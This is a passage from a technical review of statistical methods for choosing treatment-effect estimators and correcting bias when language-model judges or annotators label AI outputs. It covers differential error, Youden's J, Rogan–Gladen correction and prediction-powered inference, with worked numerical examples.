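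*Causal Q-Aggregation for CATE Model Selection* (Lan and Syrgkanis, 2023) limits the harm from an imperfect proxy. Apart from constants, the selected model's effect error exceeds the best candidate's by at most the sum of three terms. The first is the proxy's average squared bias, which can be tiny with the doubly robust pseudo-outcome, since the bias of 0.005 in the earlier AIPW example squares to 0.000025. The second is proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidates divided by the sample size, so going from 10 candidates to 415 raises it by a factor of only about 2.6. The third is the amount by which the error of the best blend of candidates is below that of the best single one. The bound holds even if no candidate is close to the truth.

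The benchmarks partly support this. In Curth and van der Schaar's simulations, plug-ins based on linear regression did much worse when a linear model could not fit the data, while pseudo-outcomes built from the same regressions still selected well. But on ACIC 2016, the doubly robust criterion had 56% excess error, and the R-risk did far worse.

The objection still holds for observational data, where the outcome and assignment models can both be wrong. Hidden confounding is worse, because it biases every proxy built from the log, and the criteria may then agree on the wrong effect. If the developer randomises the mitigation, the assignment probability e(x) is known exactly. The doubly robust pseudo-outcome is then unbiased whatever the outcome model predicts, so the objection no longer applies.

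### A set of candidates instead of a winner

With little data, even an unbiased proxy will often pick the wrong model. Guo and Gao (2026), in *Trustworthy Selection of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators*, therefore return a set of candidates that contains the best one with at least a stated probability, such as 90%. For each pair of candidates, they estimate the difference in effect error from the formula above, with the doubly robust pseudo-outcome in place of τ. In large samples this estimate is approximately normal, so its standard error can be used in a test. For each candidate, they then test the hypothesis that no rival is better, and keep the candidate unless they can reject that hypothesis.

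A simple version of the test compares the candidate with the rival that beats it by the most standard errors. Among many rivals, one may look better by luck, so the rejection threshold has to rise with their number, even if most are clearly worse than the candidate. Guo and Gao instead average the comparisons, with weights that grow exponentially with how much each rival seems to beat the candidate. Clearly worse rivals get almost no weight, and the threshold stays at that of a single comparison, which is 1.28 standard errors for a 90% guarantee.

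The procedure estimates both the weights and the auxiliary models from the data, so it has to apply them to cases it didn't use to estimate them. Guo and Gao split the cases into two halves and use auxiliary models trained on one half to compute the pseudo-outcomes in the other. Within each half, they calculate the weights for one part from the remaining parts. When they skipped this double split in a simulation, the set excluded the best candidate too often.

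They tested the procedure on ACIC 2016, IHDP and Twins with seven causal forests (random forests adapted to estimate effects) that differed only in the number and depth of their trees. At a target of 90%, the set missed the best candidate in 2–4% of 100 repetitions and included 0.5 to 0.8 inferior candidates on average, compared with 0.9 to 1.1 for the simple version of the test.

In the earlier experiment, model Q predicts the correct effect of −0.10 for every prompt, while a rival predicts −0.20 for low-risk prompts and 0 for high-risk ones. The rival's effect error is 0.01, and with 100 conversations the estimated difference between the models' errors has a standard error of 0.014. An evaluator who picks whichever model scores better will pick the rival in about 24% of samples. Suppose the evaluator instead drops a model only when it scores worse by more than 1.28 standard errors. This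 rule drops Q in about 2% of samples, but it also keeps the rival in about 72%, so the evaluator will usually be left with both models. Both predict that the mitigation lowers the harm rate by 0.10 on average, but their predictions differ by prompt risk. The evaluator can therefore report the average and say that the data don't yet show which prompts benefit.

An evaluator who needs a single estimate can also combine the candidate models. Lan and Syrgkanis choose the weights by penalising each model's own error as well as the error of the combination. They prove that this removes the third term from their bound, the added error from having to select one model.

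Guo and Gao's guarantee holds as the sample grows, and it requires good overlap, a unique best candidate, and auxiliary models that are accurate and change little when one case changes. They used a neural network for the auxiliary models, for which they have simulations but no proof of this stability. The guarantee also concerns only the best of the candidates compared, and all of them may be bad. A simple precaution is to add a candidate that predicts no effect for any case. If it stays in the set, the data have not ruled out that it is the best candidate.

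### Simulated effects and real outcomes

Most of these results depend on simulated outcomes, because otherwise nobody could compute the effect error. Simulation also lets researchers change one thing at a time, as Curth and van der Schaar did with confounding. But whoever writes the simulation decides, knowingly or not, which candidates will do well. Outcomes that jump at cutoffs favour trees, and an effect that is a weighted sum of the inputs favours linear regression.

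*Real vs. Semi-Simulated* (Panagopoulos, 2026) compared 19 estimators on 112 semi-simulated datasets and five real ones. On the semi-simulated data, the estimator with the lowest effect error ranked, on average, about 12th by Qini but between fourth and fifth by outcome error. Outcome error, which measures only prediction, was thus closer to the ranking by true effects than Qini, which was designed for targeting treatments. Panagopoulos concludes that effect error is a poor guide to the measures that matter in practice. But ranking measures such as Qini agreed only modestly with one another (Kendall's tau of 0.36), compared with 0.26 for their agreement with measures based on the true effects. Much of the disagreement may be noise in the ranking measures, and some is expected because ranking cases and estimating their effects are different tasks.

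Panagopoulos's stronger finding is that estimators that did well on simulated datasets often did not do well on real ones, even when judged by the same observable measures. A more closely matched comparison used Criteo, an advertising dataset of almost 14 million people, and a version with the same people and treatments but simulated outcomes. The leading estimator differed between the two, although several good ones stayed near the top. This comparison covered only six estimators, and it used truth-based measures for the simulated version but observable ones for the real data. Because the real data contain no individual effects, they can't show which of the two leaders estimates those effects better.

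Real randomised trials can get closer to an answer. Yu and Sun took 12 of them and drew biased samples in which treatment depended on participants' characteristics, as it would in observational data. They trained 16 effect models on each biased sample and scored them on separate cases from the trial, where the treatment probability was known. Their score is the effect error minus the average squared effect, the unknown quantity that cancels when two candidates are compared. A model that predicts no effect scores exactly zero, so a model with a positive score is worse than predicting no effect.

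Across 43,200 samples, 62% of the fitted models were worse than predicting no effect. Where a single constant effect was a useful estimate, only 20% of the models beat it. Variants of the S-learner, which trains one outcome model purely to predict, ranked first 56% of the time. Models built on the R-risk and the doubly robust pseudo-outcome did worse, even though those formulas are sound ways to compare models. This is possibly because S-learners tend to shrink estimated effects towards zero, which helps when true effects are small or vary little. Although S-learners are trained only for prediction, a score that targets the effect was needed to find that they were often the best effect models on these data.

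## Language-model judges: accuracy and the estimated difference between two AI systems

The methods so far assume that each recorded outcome is correct. In AI evaluation, the recorded outcome is often the verdict of a judge, a language model that grades another AI system's outputs, and some verdicts are wrong. But AI evaluators have an advantage over doctors because they can run the same prompts with and without a mitigation. This gives them both potential outcomes for every prompt, so there is no confounding in the comparison.

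The estimand is the change in the true harm rate when a new system replaces an old one on the same prompts. It equals θ_B − θ_A, where θ_A is the share of the old system's answers that are harmful and θ_B is the same share for the new system. The true label is usually a careful human rater's verdict, and developers tend to choose the judge that agrees with such raters most often.

### How a judge's errors change a difference

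Two numbers describe the errors of a judge that answers yes or no. Its sensitivity s is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and its specificity c is the share of harmless answers that it passes. The judged harm rate p counts the harmful answers it flags correctly and the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

p = θs + (1 − θ)(1 − c).

Collecting the terms in θ gives

p = Jθ + (1 − c), where J = s + c − 1.

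This J is Youden's J, an old measure of diagnostic tests. It equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags harmful and harmless answers equally often. If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both systems, the term 1 − c cancels when we subtract one judged rate from the other:

p_B − p_A = J(θ_B − θ_A).

If J is positive, the judged difference then has the right sign but is too small. With a J of 0.6, a true fall of ten percentage points is measured as a fall of six.

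If the error rates differ between the systems, two more terms appear:

p_B − p_A = J_A(θ_B − θ_A) + θ_B(s_B − s_A) − (1 − θ_B)(c_B − c_A).

These terms are the differential error, which can make two equally safe systems look different or hide a real difference. Specificity usually matters more than sensitivity because most answers are harmless. At a true harm rate of 10%, a one-point drop in specificity raises the judged harm rate by 0.9 points, while a one-point drop in sensitivity lowers it by 0.1 points.

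Since the 1950s, epidemiologists have studied the bias that arises when they compare two groups of patients using a test that works better in one group than in the other. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applies their reasoning to language-model judges. The bias depends on how the direction and size of the judge's errors differ between the two AI systems, not on its accuracy over both systems together. An evaluator therefore has to ask whether those errors preserve, inflate or reverse the difference between the systems being compared.

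### A more accurate judge that reverses the effect

Suppose a mitigation lowers the true harm rate from 0.20 to 0.10. Judge 1 has a sensitivity of 0.95 on both systems, but its specificity falls from 0.95 on the original system to 0.80 on the mitigated one. Perhaps the mitigated system declines requests by explaining the danger, and the judge labels some of these explanations as harmful. Judge 2 has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 on both systems.

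| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of verdicts that are right | 88% | 80% |
| Brier score | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| AUC | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Judged harm rate before (true rate 0.20) | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Judged harm rate after (true rate 0.10) | 0.275 | 0.26 |
| Judged change (true change −0.10) | +0.045 | −0.06 |

The first three rows pool equal numbers of answers from the two systems. For verdicts of 0 or 1, the Brier score is the share of wrong verdicts, and the AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Judge 1 is better on all three measures, but according to its verdicts the mitigation made the system more dangerous. Judge 2 gets the direction right, and dividing its estimated difference of −0.06 by its J of 0.6 gives exactly −0.10.

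For Judge 1, the true effect contributes 0.9 × (−0.10) = −0.09 to the judged change, and the lost specificity contributes 0.9 × 0.15 = +0.135, so the result is a false rise of 0.045. A drop in specificity from 0.95 to 0.85 would have been enough to make the mitigation look useless. If we treat the two systems' results as independent, the false rise reaches two standard errors at about 750 conversations per system.

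### When two harm rates are comparable

Safety teams often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attacker gets the system to comply. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that are together sufficient for comparing such rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the quantities behind the two rates be worth comparing. This can fail when studies count success differently. A system that gives a harmful answer in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 attempts. One study may therefore report 1% and another 63% for the same system and requests, and a better judge would not reconcile them.

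The second condition is measurement validity, which means that each rate has to be a good measure of the quantity it is meant to measure. Poorly chosen prompts can violate this condition. Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten supposedly harmful prompts about politics from an earlier study and found that answering one would clearly violate the provider's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence about safety.

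The judge is the other source. In one of their examples, both systems have a true attack success rate of 0.50 and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the judged rates are 0.46 and 0.60. These figures imply a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on the first system, compared with 0.90 and 0.70 on the second. J is 0.6 on both systems, so the AUC is 0.80 on both. A judge can therefore have the same accuracy, AUC and J on two systems and still make one look much less safe, because it errs towards "harmless" on one and towards "harmful" on the other.

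Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which judges often misclassified one model's distinctive way of answering safely as compliance, but rarely made this error on other models. The comparison of attack methods has the same weakness because some methods produce confused answers that judges tend to count as successes.

A mitigation can also create differential error even if the judge treats any given answer the same way as before. Suppose half of the old system's harmful answers are blatant, and the judge flags all of these but only 60% of the subtle ones. Its sensitivity is then 0.80. If the mitigation removes the blatant half, only subtle harmful answers remain and sensitivity drops to 0.60. With a specificity of 0.95 throughout, the judged harm rate falls from 0.20 to 0.105. Dividing this change by the old J of 0.75 gives an effect of −0.127, when the true effect is −0.10, so the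 evaluator would overstate the mitigation's benefit by about a quarter. Mitigations probably do remove obvious harm first, so this error is likely to be common.

Some sources of differential error are easy to remove. Many judges pick the better of two answers, and they may favour whichever comes first or second. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and measured this position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of wins for the answer in one position. It ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. If a developer always put the new system's answer in the same position, Qwen 3 8B could give it about 69% or 31% of wins against an equally good rival. Repeating the test would not reveal the bias, because Qwen 3 8B gave nearly the same verdicts each time. Showing every pair in both orders, or in random order, spreads the bias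 evenly over the two systems.

Norman and colleagues also found little evidence that judges favor longer answers. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, far weaker than work from 2023 suggests. However, they used only one set of grading instructions, and a judge without a general preference for long answers can still misjudge answers written in one system's style.

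### Choosing a judge by agreement

Plain accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a judge, even when the judge's error rates are the same for both systems. In the example above, a judge that called every answer harmless would be right 85% of the time, since 80% of the old system's answers and 90% of the new one's are harmless. It would beat Judge 2 on accuracy but report no harm from either system. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, Ahmed, Sahai and colleagues had 14 language models evaluate feedback on 366 faulty student programs. The models recognised over 96% of the correct feedback but under 25% of the incorrect feedback, so J was below 0.25. A judge with rates of 0.96 and 0.25 would still be right 89% of the time on a system that gives correct feedback nine times in ten. But if the system got worse, the measured drop in its rate of correct feedback would be only about a fifth of the real drop.

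Cohen's kappa is a common alternative. It subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance and divides by the most that could remain:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

On MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons with expert labels, Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best by kappa, agreed with the experts in 85% of comparisons but had a kappa of only 0.51. Rankings also depended on the benchmark, with Llama 3.3 70B placing 5th of 21 on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, whose labels reflect objective correctness. A judge's rank on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence of its rank on a developer's own prompts, and even weaker evidence of whether it errs equally on two systems. In the two-judge example, kappa is 0.64 for Judge 1 and 0.43 for Judge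 2, so choosing by kappa would also select Judge 1, which reverses the effect.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, propose choosing judges by Youden's J or by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1)/2, so it ranks judges in the same order as J, and for yes-or-no verdicts it equals the AUC. They argue from how evaluators use judges, which is to compare how often systems show some behaviour. If the judge has the same error rates on both systems, the judged difference is J times the true difference. J also doesn't depend on how common harm is in the test set or on which label counts as positive, whereas accuracy depends on the first, and precision and F1 depend on both. A judge that calls everything harmless gets a balanced accuracy of 0.5, the same as guessing.

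Balanced accuracy therefore tracks the estimand if error rates are stable across systems. If they aren't, it can mislead like any other pooled score, and it is higher for Judge 1, at 0.91 against 0.80. It also doesn't capture how precisely a judge estimates the difference between systems. Suppose two judges each have the same error rates on both systems and a J of 0.6, but one has sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.70 and the other has these numbers swapped. To detect the fall in harm from 0.20 to 0.10 at two standard errors, the first needs about 530 conversations per system and the second about 340, because false alarms on the many harmless answers add noise.

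All of these measures assume that the human label is clear. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines tasks where more than one rating is reasonable. For a sarcastic remark, both "toxic" and "not toxic" may be defensible, but raters usually have to pick one. A judge and a human who agree that both ratings are defensible may still pick differently. Agreement with forced choices therefore depends partly on whether the judge chooses between defensible ratings the way the raters do.

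Guerdan and colleagues compared their method of choosing a language-model judge with the standard one, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial language models. Their method compares all the ratings that humans and judges consider reasonable. The chosen judges filtered content and estimated how many outputs had a given property, and those chosen by the standard method performed up to 31% worse. When judges estimated the share of summaries that were fluent, the judge that was best on one agreement measure had an error 0.28 larger than the least biased judge's.

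The 31% is a maximum, and selecting by agreement did find the right judge on some tasks. The existing data recorded only forced choices by humans, so the experiments had to try different assumptions about which other ratings the humans would have accepted. The error in a single rate may exaggerate the problem for a comparison of two systems, since a judge that overstates toxicity by 0.28 on both still gets the difference right. As a remedy, asking raters for every reasonable rating on about 100 items worked almost as well as having such ratings for all items.

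### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Evaluators can also keep an imperfect judge and correct its rates. Rogan and Gladen showed in 1978 how to do this for medical screening tests, by solving the equation for the judged rate for θ:

θ̂ = (p̂ + ĉ − 1)/(ŝ + ĉ − 1).

The evaluator estimates ŝ and ĉ from a calibration set, a sample of answers with both human labels and judge verdicts. For Judge 2, the formula gives (0.32 − 0.20)/0.6 = 0.20 before the mitigation and (0.26 − 0.20)/0.6 = 0.10 after it, which are the true rates.

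In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) adapt the correction to language-model judges and add a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in ŝ and ĉ. They simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels. Their 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw judged rate almost never did, except at a few true rates where the judge's false positives and false negatives cancel.

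The correction needs many human labels. For the same judge and a judged rate of 0.3, getting an interval narrower than 0.1 requires about 200 human labels, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. On votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare anonymous models, the intervals for six models' win rates were 0.18 to 0.27 wide. An evaluator can narrow them somewhat by labelling a small pilot sample first and then concentrating further labelling on whichever class of answers contributes more uncertainty.

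Someone with a fixed budget for human labels could also skip the judge and estimate the harm rate from the labels directly. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge is more precise. With unlimited verdicts, many labels and equal sensitivity and specificity q, it wins only if

θ(1 − θ) > q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)².

The left side is at most 0.25, so the judge can't help at any harm rate unless q exceeds about 0.85. At a harm rate of 10%, q must exceed 0.93. Judge 2 has a q of 0.80, so it doesn't help at any harm rate. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition either, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

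Correcting the estimated difference between two systems can take far fewer human labels if the judge has the same error rates on both. The evaluator can then label answers from only one system and use the same J for both, so the corrected difference is (p̂_B − p̂_A)/Ĵ. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change the sign, so the evaluator needs no human labels to estimate the direction of the effect. With unlimited verdicts from Judge 2 and 100 labelled answers from the old system, the standard error of the corrected difference is about 0.017. Without a judge, 100 labelled answers from each system give a standard error of 0.05.

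Differential error turns this advantage into a liability. Write D for the last two terms of the equation for unequal errors. The judged difference is then J_A(θ_B − θ_A) + D, and dividing by J_A gives

(θ_B − θ_A) + D/J_A.

Dividing by J restores the true difference to full size, but it also enlarges the differential error. For Judge 1, dividing by the old system's J changes the estimate from +0.045 to +0.05. If the two systems are equally safe, there is no true difference to restore, so the correction can only magnify the error.

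### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference uses the human labels to measure how far the judge is off on average, instead of estimating its sensitivity and specificity. The basic estimate is

θ̂ = p̂ + (Ȳ − p̂_cal),

where p̂ is the judged rate on all answers, Ȳ is the harm rate in the calibration set according to human raters, and p̂_cal is the judged rate in that set. It has the same structure as the AIPW estimator, with predictions for every case and a correction from the cases whose outcomes are known. Researchers also use the method for regressions on language-model labels.

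A newer version, PPI++, adds a factor λ that determines how much the estimate relies on the judge:

θ̂ = Ȳ + λ(p̂ − p̂_cal).

With λ = 1 this is the basic estimate, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The analyst picks the λ that gives the estimate the lowest variance. With unlimited verdicts, that λ is θ(1 − θ)J/[p(1 − p)], or 0.44 for Judge 2 on the old system. As J approaches zero, λ does too, so a useless judge does not make the estimate less precise. Rogan–Gladen, by contrast, becomes unstable because it divides by J. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) confirms in theory and simulations that PPI++ is more precise than Rogan–Gladen, especially when the judge is close to guessing.

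Rogan–Gladen requires the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same on the calibration set and the answers under test, but allows the harm rate to differ. Prediction-powered inference requires the calibration answers to be a representative sample from the system under test.

Calibration sets often violate the second requirement because harm is rare and evaluators deliberately collect harmful examples until they make up half the set. Judge 2 flags half of such a set, the same share as the human labels, so its average discrepancy there is zero. Basic prediction-powered inference then leaves the mitigated system's judged rate at 0.26, while Rogan–Gladen corrects it to 0.10. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with a true rate of 0.5 in the test data and between 0.25 and 0.75 in the calibration data. Of the estimators they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased.

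However, stable sensitivity is a strong assumption, because deliberately collected harmful examples may be more blatant than the harmful answers of a real system. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a related problem in estimating the share of views on online platforms that go to violating content. If the labelling model makes more mistakes on widely seen or high-risk posts, error rates from a convenient validation set are wrong for this estimate, and so is the Rogan–Gladen correction based on them. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* leaves open how to handle error rates that vary from answer to answer.

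### Corrections on real model comparisons

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested these methods on comparisons between systems. The simulations used a true difference of 0.05 and kept J at 0.3 on the first system while raising it in steps on the second. When J differed by 0.3 between the systems, the Rogan–Gladen correction with shared calibration was more biased than the raw scores, and its confidence intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++ with separate labels for each system stayed comparatively stable.

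Fiedler then compared two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. The positive class here is a correct answer, not a harmful one. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration. The shared correction used labels only for Qwen 2.5, as if a developer were comparing a new model with one it had already checked. The table shows the estimated accuracy of Gemma 3 minus that of Qwen 2.5.

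| Subject (true difference) | Judge | J on Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5 | Raw | Shared Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology (+0.048) | Mistral Large | 0.09, 0.38 | −0.127 | −0.330 | +0.149 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18, 0.53 | −0.115 | −0.218 | +0.137 |
| Math (+0.003) | Mistral Large | 0.40, 0.52 | −0.046 | −0.089 | −0.009 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64, 0.67 | −0.038 | −0.057 | −0.008 |
| Law (+0.026) | Mistral Large | 0.14, 0.18 | +0.025 | +0.126 | +0.011 |
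| | Gemma 4 31B | 0.39, 0.49 | −0.040 | −0.081 | +0.010 |
| Engineering (+0.012) | Mistral Large | 0.34, 0.45 | +0.093 | +0.208 | +0.044 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 0.37, 0.43 | +0.012 | +0.029 | +0.055 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was slightly more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw scores from the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 3 well behind. The judge accepted 99% of Qwen 2.5's correct answers and only 75% of Gemma 3's. Since 77% of Gemma 3's answers were correct, this gap in sensitivity alone lowered its judged accuracy by about 0.19. Correcting the raw difference by dividing it by the J for Qwen 2.5 enlarged it to −0.330, with a 95% interval from −0.493 to −0.194. The correction made the estimate much worse, and the interval excluded the true difference, which was slightly above zero.

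The shared correction was further from the truth than the raw scores in all eight comparisons, while PPI++ was closer in six. But PPI++ was unreliable in biology, where its interval for Mistral Large, 0.059 to 0.237, excluded the true difference. Doubling the number of labels narrowed the interval without moving it much closer to the truth. The single random split of the questions may explain part of this error, since it could have left an unrepresentative calibration set. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections for the two models avoided the error, but their interval in biology was wide, from −0.635 to +0.528.

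A judge with a higher J can give a worse estimate of the difference between two models, as the law results show. Mistral Large had a very low J and put the two models' accuracy at 0.72 and 0.70, when the true values were 0.33 and 0.31. Because it overestimated both by almost the same amount, its estimate of the difference was nearly perfect. Gemma 4 31B had more than twice the J but got the sign of the difference wrong. In math and biology, Gemma 4 31B again had a clearly higher J, but its raw estimates of the difference were only slightly more accurate. In engineering, the two judges had almost the same average J, yet one estimate was off by 0.08 and the other was exactly right. Fiedler attributes the accurate raw estimates to luck, and two models and four subjects are too few to establish how often J is a poor guide to the accuracy of the estimated difference.

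The task may also have made the judges look less accurate than they were. Fiedler asked them whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, but scored them on whether the final answer was correct. A judge that rejected bad reasoning was therefore marked wrong if the model had still chosen the right option. Differences in how the two models write out their reasoning could explain some of the differential error, which might be smaller when judges grade what the human labels record.

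Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference between the two values, with confidence intervals. In biology, this would have clearly revealed a problem, since the difference for Mistral Large was −0.289 (interval −0.456 to −0.125). In math, the interval included zero for both judges, but the shared correction still produced a significant difference between two nearly equal models. The example from Chouldechova and colleagues shows that even a J difference of exactly zero does not guarantee that the shared correction is accurate. Sensitivity and specificity for each system are more informative, and Fiedler's reporting checklist also includes them.

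### What accuracy is worth after correction

Checking for differential error requires human labels on outputs from both systems, which removes much of the saving in labels from shared calibration. In the two-judge example, Judge 1's drop in specificity would reach two standard errors with about 42 labels per system. The evaluator can then use these labels to correct each system's rate separately. The table shows how many labels per system are needed for the true change of −0.10 to reach two standard errors, assuming unlimited judge verdicts, random samples and independent results for the two systems.

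| Method | With Judge 1 | With Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 100 | 100 |
| Rogan–Gladen for each system | 129 | 356 |
| PPI++ for each system | 44 | 77 |

Judge 1 becomes the better choice when the evaluator corrects its verdicts separately for each system. The human labels from each system measure the judge's error on that system, so its differential error no longer biases the estimate. Its accuracy then reduces the number of labels the evaluator needs. A predictive score is therefore a much better guide to choosing a judge when the evaluator corrects the result with human labels from every system than when the evaluator compares the raw verdicts.

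*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) supports this use of judges with small samples. It uses simulated judges that favour one group, avoid the ends of the rating scale or occasionally make very large mistakes, as well as verdicts from real judges. With real judges, tests corrected by prediction-powered inference falsely reported a difference between equally good systems at about the intended rate.

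A valid correction can still be too imprecise to be useful. In the case study of *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, the correction moved the estimate in the right direction, but the interval was too wide for it to replace human ratings of paired answers. Pairing helps most when both systems answer the same prompts. If the mitigation makes harmful answers harmless on 10% of prompts and changes no other label, the difference per prompt has a variance of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for independent samples. People could then detect the effect at two standard errors by rating both answers to 36 prompts, without using a judge.

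## Language-model annotators: label accuracy and the effects estimated from the labels

Fiedler's tests of judges covered only two judges and four subjects. Social scientists have much more evidence on the same problem, because they use language models as annotators, which label tweets, news reports and essays, and then analyse the labels statistically. When many annotators label texts that people have also labelled, researchers can compare each annotator's accuracy with the error in the conclusion drawn from its labels.

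### How label errors shift an effect

Let Z be 1 for treated cases and 0 for the others, and let Y be the true outcome. The annotator's label is Y + ε, where ε is its error. Regressing Y on Z gives a slope of Cov(Z, Y)/Var(Z), which is the difference in average outcome between the two groups. Call this difference β. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, work out the slope when the analyst uses the labels instead:

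Cov(Z, Y + ε)/Var(Z) = β + Cov(Z, ε)/Var(Z).

The last term is the bias. Suppose a share p of the cases got the treatment, and their average error is δ higher than that of the rest. Then Cov(Z, ε) is p(1 − p)δ and Var(Z) is p(1 − p), so the bias is δ.

Annotation errors that average zero can still reverse the sign of an estimated effect. Suppose an annotator overstates the harm rate by 3 percentage points with a mitigation and understates it by 3 points without it. If the two groups are the same size, its estimate of the overall harm rate is correct. But δ, the difference between the two errors, is 6 points, so a mitigation that lowers harm by 5 points appears to raise it by 1.

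Accuracy limits δ. With yes-or-no labels and two groups of equal size, an annotator that is right 95% of the time can shift the difference in rates by at most 0.10. If only a tenth of the cases got the treatment, the limit rises to 0.50, because all the errors could fall among them. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that an annotator with 95% accuracy can cause "arbitrary bias". That is too strong for a simple difference in rates, but a shift of 0.10 could still hide or reverse an effect of 0.05.

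*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulates a drug study with 10,000 patients in which annotators read medical notes for signs of an adverse reaction. The first annotator flips 15% of labels at random. The second misses 25% of reactions among treated patients and 1% among untreated patients. The third misses 3% among treated patients and 30% among untreated patients. The true reaction rates are about 0.50 with the drug and 0.30 without it. The average errors in the table follow from these rates and the annotators' errors.

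| | Accuracy | Average error, treated | Average error, untreated | δ | Estimated coefficient (truth: 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 85% | 0 | +0.060 | −0.060 | 0.62 |
| Annotator 2 | 94% | −0.125 | −0.003 | −0.122 | 0.37 |
| Annotator 3 | 94% | −0.015 | −0.090 | +0.075 | 1.43 |

The least accurate annotator gives the best estimate, though it is only slightly better than the third annotator's. Its errors are random, but its δ isn't zero because equal error rates in both groups still multiply the difference between the groups by J, which is 0.7 here.

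### 2,361 hypotheses

A simulation can show that accuracy may mislead, but not how often it does. The largest test, *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), used 37 labelling tasks from 21 published datasets, including judging whether a text is humorous and whether a manifesto sentence is economically left-wing or right-wing. Eighteen language models labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels.

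Baumann and colleagues then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts. For each one they ran a logistic regression on the human labels and another on each set of model labels, and compared the conclusions at the usual 5% significance level. They distinguish four errors:

- Type I: the model's labels show a significant difference and the human labels do not.
- Type II: the human labels show a significant difference and the model's labels do not.
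- Type S: both differences are significant but have opposite signs.
- Type M: both are significant with the same sign, but the sizes differ. The score is the average relative error in size.

Their overall risk of a wrong conclusion is half the sum of the first three rates, so that hypotheses with and without a real difference count equally.

| Annotator | Overall risk | Type I | Type II | Type S | Type M |
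|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% | 77% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% | – |

Baumann and colleagues measured annotation performance by F1, which combines the share of a model's positive labels that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. Across the 18 models, higher F1 went with a lower risk of wrong conclusions, and larger models did better on both. Within single tasks the relation was weaker and varied widely, with correlations between F1 and risk ranging from −0.46 to −0.02. In one task, on whether school essays mention becoming a housewife, some combinations of model and prompt reached an F1 of 93% but still gave the wrong conclusion for half of the hypotheses.

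They also fitted a regression to predict which individual conclusions would be wrong. It explained only 15.4% of the variance, and F1 accounted for 7.7% of that, or about 1% of the total. Whether the original analysis had found a significant difference accounted for 57% of the explained variance, the task for 21%, and the distance from the significance threshold for 10%. Prompt style accounted for almost none.

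The 1% understates how useful F1 is, because a single right-or-wrong outcome is very noisy and the regression also attributed some of the variation to the task and the model. F1 did help somewhat in choosing an annotator. Picking the model that performed best on a human-labelled sample lowered the risk by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o. But F1 is a poor guide to whether a particular conclusion is right. A p-value near 0.05 is a better warning, and the analyst can see it without human labels.

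Some of the 31% comes from p-values that fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's labels give 0.06, the conclusion counts as wrong although the two estimates may be almost equal. Type M error avoids this problem, but the results are still poor. When GPT-4o's labels led to the correct conclusion about a difference, its estimated size was within 10% of the human-labelled estimate in only 2.7% of cases.

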